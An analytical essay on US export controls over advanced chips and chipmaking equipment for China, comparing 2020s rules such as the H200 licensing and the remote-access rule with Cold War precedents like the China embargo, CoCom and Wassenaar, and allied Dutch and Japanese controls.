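In the rule, BIS also warns foreign governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. The Battle Act of 1951 contained a similar threat to allies, which no President carried out.

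Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

#### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it does not cover a sale to a data centre in Texas. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This is a gap in a rule meant to limit China's computing power, although American officials can inspect data centres in the United States.

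BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, saying that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, and a data centre operator may find it hard to tell which a customer is using them for.

The first effects were still large. Nanos and colleagues cite a South Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. It is too early to know how much of this will last, because BIS has had little time to decide licence applications.

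### Whether any earlier regime reached as far

The table compares the main claims that the United States has made over foreign-made goods and foreign services.

| Rule | Connection to the United States | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| China embargo, 1950–1971 | American owners | Almost anything their foreign companies sold to China |
| Foreign direct product rule, 1959 | Controlled American technology | Strategic goods for communist countries |
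| Pipeline sanctions, 1982 | American owners, or American technology under licence | Oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union |
| Huawei rule, 2020 | American chipmaking technology, software or equipment | Chips for Huawei |
| Advanced computing rule, 2022 | The same | The most powerful chips for any buyer in China |
| Equipment rule, 2024 | A chip in the machine made with American equipment | Listed chipmaking machines for China, with exempt countries |
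| Remote access rule, 2026 | Advanced chips under US control | More than 12 million TPP for Chinese-headquartered companies |

The China embargo went further than today's rules in one respect, because the Treasury Department applied it to foreign companies under American control even if their goods contained nothing American. In 1965 the Treasury told Fruehauf, an American maker of truck trailers, to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers for China. A French court appointed a temporary administrator to run the subsidiary so that it could carry out the contract. Today a French company with American owners can sell trailers to China without US approval, unless some other control applies.

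Ownership was a weak basis for control, however, because a Chinese buyer could usually find a supplier with no American shareholders. The modern rules depend on chipmaking equipment that every leading factory needs, so a buyer has few alternatives. These rules have also lasted much longer than the pipeline sanctions, which relied on a similar legal claim. For advanced chips, no earlier regime gave the United States as much control over sales between foreigners.

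Cold War officials worried about who used powerful computers. CoCom relied on promises of peaceful use and visits by the seller, and American licences for supercomputers could also limit who had access to them. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration tried to keep Soviet-bloc scholars off supercomputers at American universities, and the universities objected. But these conditions applied to particular machines and users, and there seems to have been no general limit on how much computing time a foreign company could sell to a communist customer. There was also less need for one, because telephone lines then carried data very slowly.

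The US Bureau of Industry and Security had already placed rented computing outside the Export Administration Regulations by the time fast networks made renting practical. For three years after November 2023, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Singapore, even though selling the same chips to its Singapore office required a US licence.

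## Which Chinese buyers are covered and how licences are decided

For most of the Cold War, a buyer's location in China mattered more than anything else about it. American officials refused every Chinese buyer from 1950 to 1971 and then judged sales one at a time. In the late 2010s they began to build policy around particular companies. Since October 2022 location has again mattered most, but only for a short list of goods.

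### The embargo and the first China differential

US controls on trade with China were much milder at first than an embargo. In early 1949, according to Huang's *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*, officials divided strategic goods for China into two classes. They refused all licences for goods of direct military use, and licensed machinery and other multipurpose goods after confirming that the use was civilian. All other goods could be exported without a licence.

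The Korean War ended that system within six months. Four days after the fighting began in June 1950, the State Department told two oil companies to stop shipping petroleum to China, although petroleum had not previously counted as strategic. In July the Commerce Department revoked licences for the multipurpose goods. In December, after Chinese troops had entered the war, it began requiring a licence for every commodity going to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao. Licences for the mainland were practically unobtainable. Two weeks later the government froze Chinese assets and banned imports from China. Trade between the two countries fell from $191 million in 1950 to $25 million in 1952 and was negligible after that, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957).

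America's allies restricted about 200 more items for China than for the Soviet Union, but they could make exceptions. For most goods on the main lists, a government had to consult the other members of ChinCom, the allies' committee on export controls for China, before a sale. For the extra Chinese items, it only had to tell them afterwards. Members began to use this easier procedure freely in the second half of 1956. Exceptions for the year totalled $79 million, almost two fifths of ChinCom countries' recorded exports to China. The extra restrictions were therefore already weak when members argued over whether to keep them.

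In May 1957 France proposed ending the stricter controls on China within a year. The United States offered to lift controls on many items if its allies tightened them on the rest. Neither plan won unanimous support, and Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal then rejected a compromise that Washington had accepted. At the end of the month the British government announced that it would apply the same list to China as to the Soviet Union, and most other members followed. Time's news report *TRADE* says that in 1958 CoCom cut the number of embargoed items on the shared list from 181 to 118 and dropped its limits on quantities. European companies could then sell China trucks, turbines and civil aircraft, while American companies still could not sell it anything.

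No later regime has been as strict on paper as this embargo, but the CIA thought it had little effect on China's supplies. China could buy virtually every American product from another country, so it mainly lost American customers and money sent home by Chinese people in the United States, together worth about $75 million a year. The agency estimated that ending the allies' differential would save China only about $35 million a year in transport costs and inflated prices, since smugglers and middlemen were already supplying most of the goods. The CIA's data were incomplete, and its estimates covered trade as a whole. The United States had a much larger technical lead in computers, where a ban was harder to get round.

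### The second differential and Nixon's opening

In the late 1960s, CoCom members created a new China differential of 42 items, partly to hinder China's nuclear weapons programme. Gong explains that they did this by simplifying the licensing of these items for the Soviet Union but not for China. A Chinese buyer could still get some of them, but its supplier had to go through a slower review.

Computers were the most sensitive goods. Before the Japanese prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, visited Beijing in September 1972, a Japanese company suggested taking computers as gifts. Tanaka's government liked the idea but could not get CoCom to approve it, because the differential covered even simple computers.

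By then President Nixon had ended the American embargo. He had begun with small steps, such as allowing Italian dump trucks with General Motors engines into China. In April 1971 he lifted the general ban, and in June the White House published 47 categories of goods that companies could export, including farm products, cars and household appliances. Officials would consider computers, aircraft and locomotives case by case.

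Nixon wanted better relations with Beijing, and the State Department also argued in March 1972 that the differential hurt American companies more than their rivals. American computers and communications equipment were more advanced, so the limits blocked them but allowed simpler European and Japanese products. CoCom members abolished ChinCom in January 1972 and had removed 41 of the 42 items from the differential by March 1975, leaving only computers.

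Two applications from 1975 show how officials decided the remaining cases. The American company Burroughs wanted to sell China a B-7700 computer, which it said was no more capable than machines already sold to the Soviet Union. The French subsidiary of Control Data, another American company, wanted to sell China a Cyber 172 for offshore oil exploration, under a $6.7 million contract. Gong describes the two machines as equally sophisticated. Officials refused the B-7700 in September 1975 and approved the Cyber 172 in October 1976.

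The main difference between the B-7700 and the Cyber 172 was what the buyer could do with them. The B-7700 had many possible uses, so officials wanted strict inspections, which China would not accept. The Cyber 172 was for processing seismic data, and Control Data offered to keep a technician at the site for 18 months. American officials also had a political motive for approving the Cyber 172, which they described as "a gesture of support to the new Chinese leadership" a month after Mao Zedong's death. Control Data did not deliver the computer until September 1979, more than four years after applying.

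### Better terms than the Soviet Union, 1979 to 1989

For most of the 1970s, Washington tried to apply the same policy to China and the Soviet Union. As relations with Moscow worsened in 1979, the Carter administration began to favour China. That October the Defense Department told its reviewers to weigh how a sale would affect the military balance, which made it possible to approve a computer for Beijing and refuse the same model to Moscow. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the other CoCom members accepted this "China tilt" in principle. Computers' share of all American export licences processed for China rose from 22% in 1979 to 41% in 1981, though these figures do not measure approval rates.

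The Reagan administration went further in 1983, when it moved China into the same licensing group as many friendly countries outside the American alliances and set technical limits below which officials would normally approve a sale. In 1985 CoCom adopted its own fast track for China, known as the green line, which covered 27 kinds of goods. For goods below the line, a member government could license a sale largely on its own authority, without waiting for every other member to agree. In about ten years, China had gone from being treated worse than the Soviet Union to being treated clearly better.

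After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States halted arms sales to China. A law passed in February 1990 suspended exports of police equipment and satellites, and directed the President to seek a halt to further easing of CoCom controls on China. Presidents could waive these measures and repeatedly did so for satellites. Most licensing of civilian technology continued. China was worse off mainly in comparison with Eastern Europe, where CoCom members relaxed their controls as communist governments fell.

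By the late 1990s officials were approving most applications for chipmaking equipment, and in 2001 they approved nearly all applications for the fastest computers.

### Naming companies: ZTE, Huawei and SMIC

Export controls based on destination impose the same licence requirement on sales to harmless and dangerous Chinese companies. The Entity List, which names particular foreign parties, lets BIS treat them differently. Exporters usually need a licence to supply a listed company with anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including goods that its competitors can buy without one.

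BIS put ZTE on the list in March 2016 for sending American equipment to Iran, but issued temporary licences that let suppliers keep selling to it. A year later, ZTE pleaded guilty and came off the list. In April 2018 BIS decided that the company had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and imposed a denial order, which is harsher and cuts a company off from almost all American goods. Because ZTE relied on American chips, it stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump intervened after the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, raised the case. The ban ended in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board.

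BIS listed Huawei and 68 affiliates in May 2019 and has never removed Huawei. The listing carried a presumption of denial, but BIS first issued temporary licences for work on existing networks and later approved many sales of less advanced goods. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it applied the strictest policy only to equipment needed to make the most advanced chips. These policies allowed BIS to license many sales to both companies while they were listed.

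Because the list identifies companies by name, it also gives them a reason to move business to companies with other names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government, and reportedly moved some research teams and chip designs to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which could then buy from American suppliers again. The Congressional Research Service also reports that several factories connected with Huawei remained unlisted, as did CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that was trying to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT could therefore buy some American chipmaking equipment that a listed rival could not.

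The country-wide rules of October 2022 made the list less important for the best chips, since every Chinese buyer now needed a licence for them. The list still matters for everything below the technical limits. A listed company normally needs a licence to buy even an ordinary American office server, which an unlisted Chinese company can buy without one.

BIS added more Chinese companies in 2025, including 42 in March and 23 in September. But by July 2026 it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report on the hearing, adds that BIS had held back listings for CXMT, the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Jeffrey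 Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that enforcing the existing list was important. But the list becomes easier to avoid if BIS doesn't update it, because new companies can take over the business of listed ones.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, a listing normally covered only the legal entity BIS named. A subsidiary that a listed company set up under a new name was a warning sign for exporters, but exports to it did not automatically need a licence. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties.

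Suppose Company A is on the Entity List and the others are not:

- **Direct ownership.** A owns 50% of B, so B is covered.
- **Ownership through another company.** B owns 60% of C, so C is covered too. A's economic share of C is only 30%, but the rule treats B as if it were listed.
- **Combined ownership.** A owns 30% of D, and another listed company owns 25%. Together they own 55%, so D is covered.
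- **A minority stake.** A owns 49% of E. The rule does not cover E, although an exporter should look more closely at the sale.

Exporters would have to find out who owns their customers, and who owns those owners. This can be difficult in China, where ownership records may be incomplete or hard for foreigners to obtain. The rule also would not have covered Honor, because Huawei kept no stake in the company after selling it.

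The rule covering unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies applied for about six weeks. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year, as part of a truce in which China suspended new restrictions on rare earth exports. The latest extension of the suspension adds only two months, to 10 January 2027. For now, a supplier can again sell ordinary goods to these subsidiaries without a licence, unless another control applies.

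### The H20 and the government's share

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when BIS began requiring one, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

The Congressional Research Service says this arrangement may violate ECRA, which bans licence fees, and the Constitution, which forbids federal taxes on exports but allows user fees for services. The 15% payment looks much more like a tax than a user fee because it rises with the value of the sale, not the cost of handling the application. The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, but that defence seems weak under ECRA, which makes no obvious exception for willing applicants. The companies, however, had little reason to sue over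 a deal that reopened a large market.

Approval led to few sales. Chinese officials said the H20 might be a security risk and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025. These low sales could be mistaken for evidence that Washington was still refusing licences.

### The conditions on the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a 25% payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the licensing change into effect on 15 January 2026. In a BIS statement, Kessler defended the change, saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

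To have an application judged on its merits, the exporter has to certify several things, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security:

- **Supply.** American customers will not face delays, and production for China will not take factory capacity from chips meant for them.
- **Quantity.** Total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
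- **The buyer.** The transaction does not break the rules on military or listed buyers, and the recipient will screen its own customers and secure the site.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance in the United States before export. It may test a sample from each batch.

The quantity limit depends on American demand. If Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it can ship up to 400,000 to China. As American companies move to newer chips, the limit will stop rising, even if Chinese demand keeps growing.

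The rule's easier policy applies only to exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. A shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chip to the United States, where it is tested and the government collects a 25% tariff ($7,500 on a chip with a declared value of $30,000). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government introduced the tariff alongside the licensing rule and gave it the same performance thresholds.

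Collecting the money as an import tariff avoids the most obvious objections to the H20 deal, because the payment is no longer formally an export tax or a licence fee. But the government exempted chips for most uses inside the United States, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. A court might therefore treat it as an export tax and strike it down, even though the government collects it when the chips enter the country.

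A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but the same company faces a presumption of denial if the data centre is in Singapore. This reverses the usual assumption that exports to China itself are riskier. The difference may reflect the terms of the deal with Beijing more than a judgement about security.

### Who held up the deliveries

By May 2026, US officials had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July they reportedly added three more, one of them a unit of ZTE. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips.

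Far fewer chips arrived.

| Date in 2026 | H200s delivered to mainland China |
|---|---|
| May | None reported |
| Mid-July | "Very few", according to Kessler |
| August | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent |
| Early November | About 10,000 each to several large internet companies |

The August figures come from *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), another Reuters report, carried by Deccan Chronicle. In November Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 chips had entered the mainland in total.

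The main obstacle was in Beijing. In January, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese officials later set up their own case-by-case import licences. They reportedly planned to admit fewer than 200,000 chips, for training AI models, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running those models. James adds that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

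By early November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to two people cited by Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). If that figure and Grunewald's estimate are both roughly right, only about one in sixteen of the chips sent had reached the mainland. Hong Kong may be a convenient place to hold them because US export rules treat it as part of China, while the mainland has separate import controls.

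Chinese companies clearly wanted more Nvidia chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under the stricter American policy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia cards that comply with the export rules.

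On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and had no plans to resume. It did not explain the decision. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October. That figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips, since it would mean a price of only $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters or not at all, or the stockpile may be smaller than Reuters' sources believed.

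The United States licensed H200 sales much more freely than deliveries suggest. But it still presumes it will refuse licences for Blackwell chips, and their prices on the unofficial market are high partly because of this.

### Licences as rewards and punishments

Some former American officials object that Washington now bargains with China over export controls, which it used to refuse to do. At the July hearing, Meeks similarly accused Trump of turning the controls into a "bargaining chip". The cases above support part of this criticism. In talks over rare earths, BIS dropped its licence requirement for ordinary chip design software and suspended the Affiliates Rule.

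Cold War governments also used export controls for diplomacy. President Eisenhower thought trade could draw communist countries away from Moscow. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to keep the China differential partly for its psychological effect, saying that a "sense of ostracism" was the greatest pressure available. CoCom gave Poland an easier exceptions procedure in 1957, and the United States proposed one for Romania in 1978. The Cyber 172 sale was a gesture to China's new leaders, and the China tilt rewarded China for opposing the Soviet Union.

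US officials now want different things in return for easing controls on China. During the Cold War, they eased controls mostly because they had come to see the Soviet Union as the greater danger and thought a stronger China might help against it. Today China is the main target of the controls, so each concession on advanced technology may strengthen the country they are meant to hold back. The returns are also narrower, such as a supply of magnets, a pause in trade restrictions or a percentage of the sale paid to the Treasury. The US government does not seem to have taken a percentage of the sale under any Cold War licence.

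China also has more to bargain with than it did in the 1950s, when it withheld coal and iron ore from Japan to press the Japanese government to abandon the ChinCom controls. The CIA estimated that ending its restrictions could bring China as much as $50 million a year from sales to Japan, so Beijing was giving up significant income. That pressure fell on a US ally, whereas rare earth restrictions hit American manufacturers directly, and many of them had no quick substitute.

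Bargaining has also made policy less predictable. The United States and its allies took months or years to change China's treatment in CoCom, so suppliers had time to adjust. The H20 went from needing no licence to being unsellable to being approved in about four months. American suppliers now have to plan for the next round of talks as well as the published rules, and Chinese customers have good reason to stock up whenever sales are allowed.

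The administration has given up some controls in the talks, but it has kept the limits on equipment for advanced Chinese factories throughout. In November 2026 it also tightened control over rented computing, ten days after it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

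## What allies agreed to

American companies have rarely been China's only possible suppliers, so US controls have always depended partly on other governments restricting sales too. During the Cold War, the allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, where any member could object to another's sale. Since 2023, the United States has relied mainly on the Netherlands and Japan, which license exports of their chipmaking machines under looser rules than the American ones.

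### How CoCom decided

CoCom was an informal body without a treaty, so it could not issue licences or punish companies. Its delegates kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods, and could change them only by unanimous consent.

A member could still sell a listed item to China if the others allowed it. Gong calls these one-time sales of embargoed items for civilian purposes "exception exports". For example, Britain would have needed the other members' approval for a British company to sell a listed computer to a Chinese weather service in 1975.

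1. The company applied to the British government for an export licence.
2. If the government favoured the sale, its delegate put the case to the committee, describing the machine, the buyer, the intended use and any safeguards against military use.
3. The other delegates asked their governments for instructions. One objection was enough to hold up the sale, though the objecting government could name conditions for withdrawing it.
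4. Once nobody objected, the British government issued the licence and enforced its conditions.

A determined government could get around this procedure. In 1972, French exporters bypassed CoCom by using a Swiss subsidiary to sell China a missile-tracking instrument. Each country also handled its own enforcement, so it was up to Japan and Norway to punish Toshiba's subsidiary and Kongsberg for their illegal sales to the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

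### Bargaining over computers, 1968 to 1980

The American delegation defended its 1968 stand against any computer sales to China by arguing that computers could help the country build more efficient nuclear warheads and more accurate missiles. The Japanese, British and French governments were trying to build computer industries that could compete with IBM, and they saw China as a customer.

The Japanese government told the State Department in October 1968 that tighter computer controls on China were "not acceptable". A month later, the British delegate proposed lifting controls on computers that were not for weapons or space exploration. The British government had been paying about half the cost of private research on high-performance computers, so it had an interest in the industry's exports. In January 1969 it offered to accept stricter limits on components and production equipment, but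 not on finished computers. The Bucy Report recommended a similar approach seven years later.

French officials saw the least danger in selling technology to China. China's leaders had listed four goals for modernisation, with the armed forces last, and the French took this to mean that civilian technology would stay in civilian use for some time. By 1977 they were considering arms sales to China as well.

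Competition for orders soon began to affect American policy. The State Department argued in April 1969 that lowering US controls to the CoCom level would let American companies compete in China and remove a source of friction with allies. But Chinese officials preferred to buy from countries that had diplomatic relations with Beijing, and the United States had none until 1979.

A pending sale could gradually weaken objections to an export, as happened with the Cyber 172, the oil exploration computer that Washington approved in 1976. Control Data's French and Canadian subsidiaries both negotiated for the contract in 1974, and the French one won. The French government then asked CoCom for an exception and pressed the Americans to decide. In March 1976 the Commerce Department offered approval on terms that included limits on the computer's use for at least three years, which the Chinese buyer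 would not accept.

The buyer accepted Control Data's offer of a technician at the site, as long as the technician did not have unrestricted access to the machine. The State Department also gave up its demand for a formal statement of end use and accepted a letter containing most of the same information. On the day the Commerce Department approved the sale, the American delegate in Paris withdrew the US objection. The objection had delayed the sale and secured some safeguards, though weaker ones than Washington first sought.

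By 1978, CoCom members were arguing about who should make a sale they were all willing to allow. The US government asked CoCom to approve an IBM 370/138 for a factory in Shenyang. The Japanese delegate objected that Japan should be the applicant, because IBM Japan assembled the computer and its main parts came from outside the United States. West Germany, which had faced similar cases, took Japan's side. The Americans withdrew their request, the Japanese government submitted its own, and CoCom approved it. IBM did not ship the computer until March 1980.

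Washington also began to avoid CoCom. In February 1979 the State Department approved a policy of asking allies to discuss sensitive sales to China directly with the United States, at the highest political level, and to keep special arrangements out of the committee. Japanese officials complained that Britain and the United States were putting diplomacy ahead of the agreed procedures.

When the United States proposed the "China tilt" to CoCom in March 1980, Norway and the Netherlands promptly agreed. The French delegate wanted further discussion and used the occasion to ask Washington to release three French sales it had been holding up.

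Gong argues that competition and cooperation among the allies together broke down the restrictions. Competition seems to explain the smaller concessions of the 1970s, since American officials mostly gave way when an ally had a particular order to protect. It is a weaker explanation for the broader loosening of 1979 and 1980, because by then Washington wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and its allies had been asking for looser controls for a decade. CoCom was therefore strict only while the United States was willing to keep objecting.

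### Wassenaar and the sales Washington could not stop

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom's veto with a promise to exchange information. It does not officially target any country, but when Christoff reviewed it for the US General Accounting Office in 2002, members informally agreed that exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea deserved special scrutiny. China was not on that list, and the Russian representative called even Iran a "normal country".

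The United States was the only Wassenaar member that treated China's purchases of chipmaking equipment as a concern, but the auditors found that its licensing was not very different from its allies'. American, European and Japanese officials had all approved equipment for China that was at least two generations more advanced than the Wassenaar list's control threshold.

Members also knew little about one another's sales. They shared no export information on 97% of the electronics items the arrangement covered. The only chipmaking machines they reported were metal organic chemical vapour deposition machines, which grow thin crystal layers for products such as radar chips. They reported these exports only twice a year, with too little detail to show what a machine could do or who would use it.

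Some other export control agreements have a "no undercut" rule, under which members promise not to make a sale that another member has recently refused. Wassenaar had no such rule, so better reporting would not have prevented the sale that the auditors described in most detail. In May 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore, an American company, sell one of these deposition machines to a research institute in Hebei, fearing that the Chinese military would use it. Aixtron, a German company, then sold the institute an equivalent machine. The US government formally protested to Germany, with no practical effect.

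The auditors saw something similar at the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing, which was using arsine and phosphine, two gases that the US government had refused to let American companies sell it. An institute official said the gases came from European and Japanese suppliers. The auditors did not check this, and the gases may have been smuggled, since the Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting the same chemicals to China.

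According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, adding an item to the Wassenaar control list requires every member's consent and can take up to three years. Russia is still a member, so the United States could hardly expect to use Wassenaar for its October 2022 chip controls.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

The United States sought help from the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries whose chipmaking machines China needed most. Under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Netherlands had already stopped ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. In early 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly agreed with the United States to restrict exports of more equipment, though the three governments have never published the deal.

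**The Netherlands** began requiring licences for more machines in September 2023. The rules, which CSIS has translated, identify equipment by its technology or performance. They covered some deposition machines and deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines with an alignment error of 1.5 nanometres or less. Immersion machines print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. In September 2024 the government added immersion models with errors of up to 2.4 nanometres, the level in the American rules. Since April 2025 it has also required licences for some measurement and inspection equipment, a requirement that applies to all destinations outside the EU, according to Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment*.

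Japan began controlling 23 types of equipment in July 2023, including machines for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. Its list is wider than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make machines for more stages of production.

The gap between the American rule of October 2022 and the Dutch and Japanese controls that followed gave Chinese factories time to stock up. CSIS cites a Financial Times analysis of customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. CoCom members also disagreed for years about what to restrict, but machines already on the list stayed under embargo during those disputes.

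The Dutch and Japanese rules resemble the American ones most closely on the machines they list. They are looser on almost everything else.

| Subject | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed machines for China | Licence, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories | Licence, with case-by-case review | Licence, reportedly with no presumption of denial |
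| Unlisted items for an advanced Chinese factory | Licence | Generally no licence | Generally no licence |
| Named Chinese chip companies | Entity List | No equivalent | A list limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Work by its own citizens at advanced Chinese factories | Licence, with exemptions | No general control | No general control |
| Foreign goods made with its technology | Foreign direct product rule | No equivalent | No equivalent |

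Lithography machines already in China need regular maintenance, which Dutch engineers can still provide under the allied rules, although controlled parts or software may need a licence. The allied rules also have no specific control on supplying Chinese companies that make chipmaking machines. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore sell China items and services that their American competitors could not.

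### Legal limits on allied governments

Legal limits partly explain what allies agreed to. The EU cannot order its members to restrict chip technology, but a member can control an unlisted item for reasons of public security, as the Dutch government did in 2023. EU governments would have to use sanctions law to restrict sales to a particular Chinese company, as the US Entity List does. Japan acted under a 1949 foreign trade law, which allowed it to list machines but not to control what foreign factories made with Japanese technology.

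In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of several chemicals used in making chips and displays. Japanese companies responded by legally moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. A Chinese buyer could get around Dutch or Japanese controls in the same way if a supplier moved production abroad, although the supplier would still have to consider American rules.

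CSIS concludes that legal limits do not fully explain the looser allied rules. This seems right, since both governments were able to control machines in 2023 once they decided to. They also had reasons to be cautious, because China was a major customer and its ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that Beijing would not "just swallow" Dutch restrictions.

South Korea matters because it makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment. Its government has used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies from taking important technology to China. But it had not matched the American controls by December 2024, so BIS did not exempt it from that month's rules. CSIS says BIS might exempt South Korea if it adopted equivalent controls.

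Taiwan has gone further than most allies. It restricts its citizens and companies from helping the Chinese chip industry, through regulations mostly separate from its export controls. In June 2025 it also put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese suppliers need permission to sell them controlled goods. At the start of that year, no ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese chip companies by name.

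### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the remaining gaps. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American rules on equipment and servicing. If they did not, the United States would impose the restrictions itself through the foreign direct product rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the rule could reach ASML's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's etching machines because both rely on American technology. A company that kept servicing such machines in China could face fines or lose access to that technology.

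Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the bill's sponsors later narrowed it but kept a ban on selling immersion lithography machines anywhere in China. The Dutch currently restrict only some models. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, complained in April that ASML planned to start shipping another immersion model, the NXT:1965i, by the end of the year. In his letter, announced in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he compared the machine to Nvidia's H20, the AI chip designed to fall just under the American limits.

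The Dutch government has fought the bill all year. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied Congress in Washington in June and told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was also working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

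The servicing ban may be the most powerful part of the bill. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough deep ultraviolet machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore take time to affect them. But without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips made on its more than 300 machines in China would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

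A full servicing ban could also cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15%, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned, according to IO+. This looks high for servicing alone, since ASML expects China to provide only about 20% of its total sales in 2026. The estimate may include lost sales of new machines.

The MATCH Act's supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the negotiated text of that bill, released on 8 December, includes the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Both houses of Congress still had to vote on the defence bill.

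### Whether a few suppliers can replace CoCom

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and it has not shipped any to China, so controlling one supplier has been enough. CoCom never had this much control over computers, because companies in at least five member countries made them, and each refused sale gave a rival a chance to win the order. A small group of allies can also act faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement, which needs Russia's consent.

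For other machines, a small group is a weaker substitute. Several companies make etching, deposition and cleaning equipment, including some in South Korea and China, so if one government blocks a sale, another company may get the order, as happened when Aixtron replaced Emcore. The allies also have much to lose. China provided a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and probably no CoCom member had a company that important that relied so heavily on Chinese customers.

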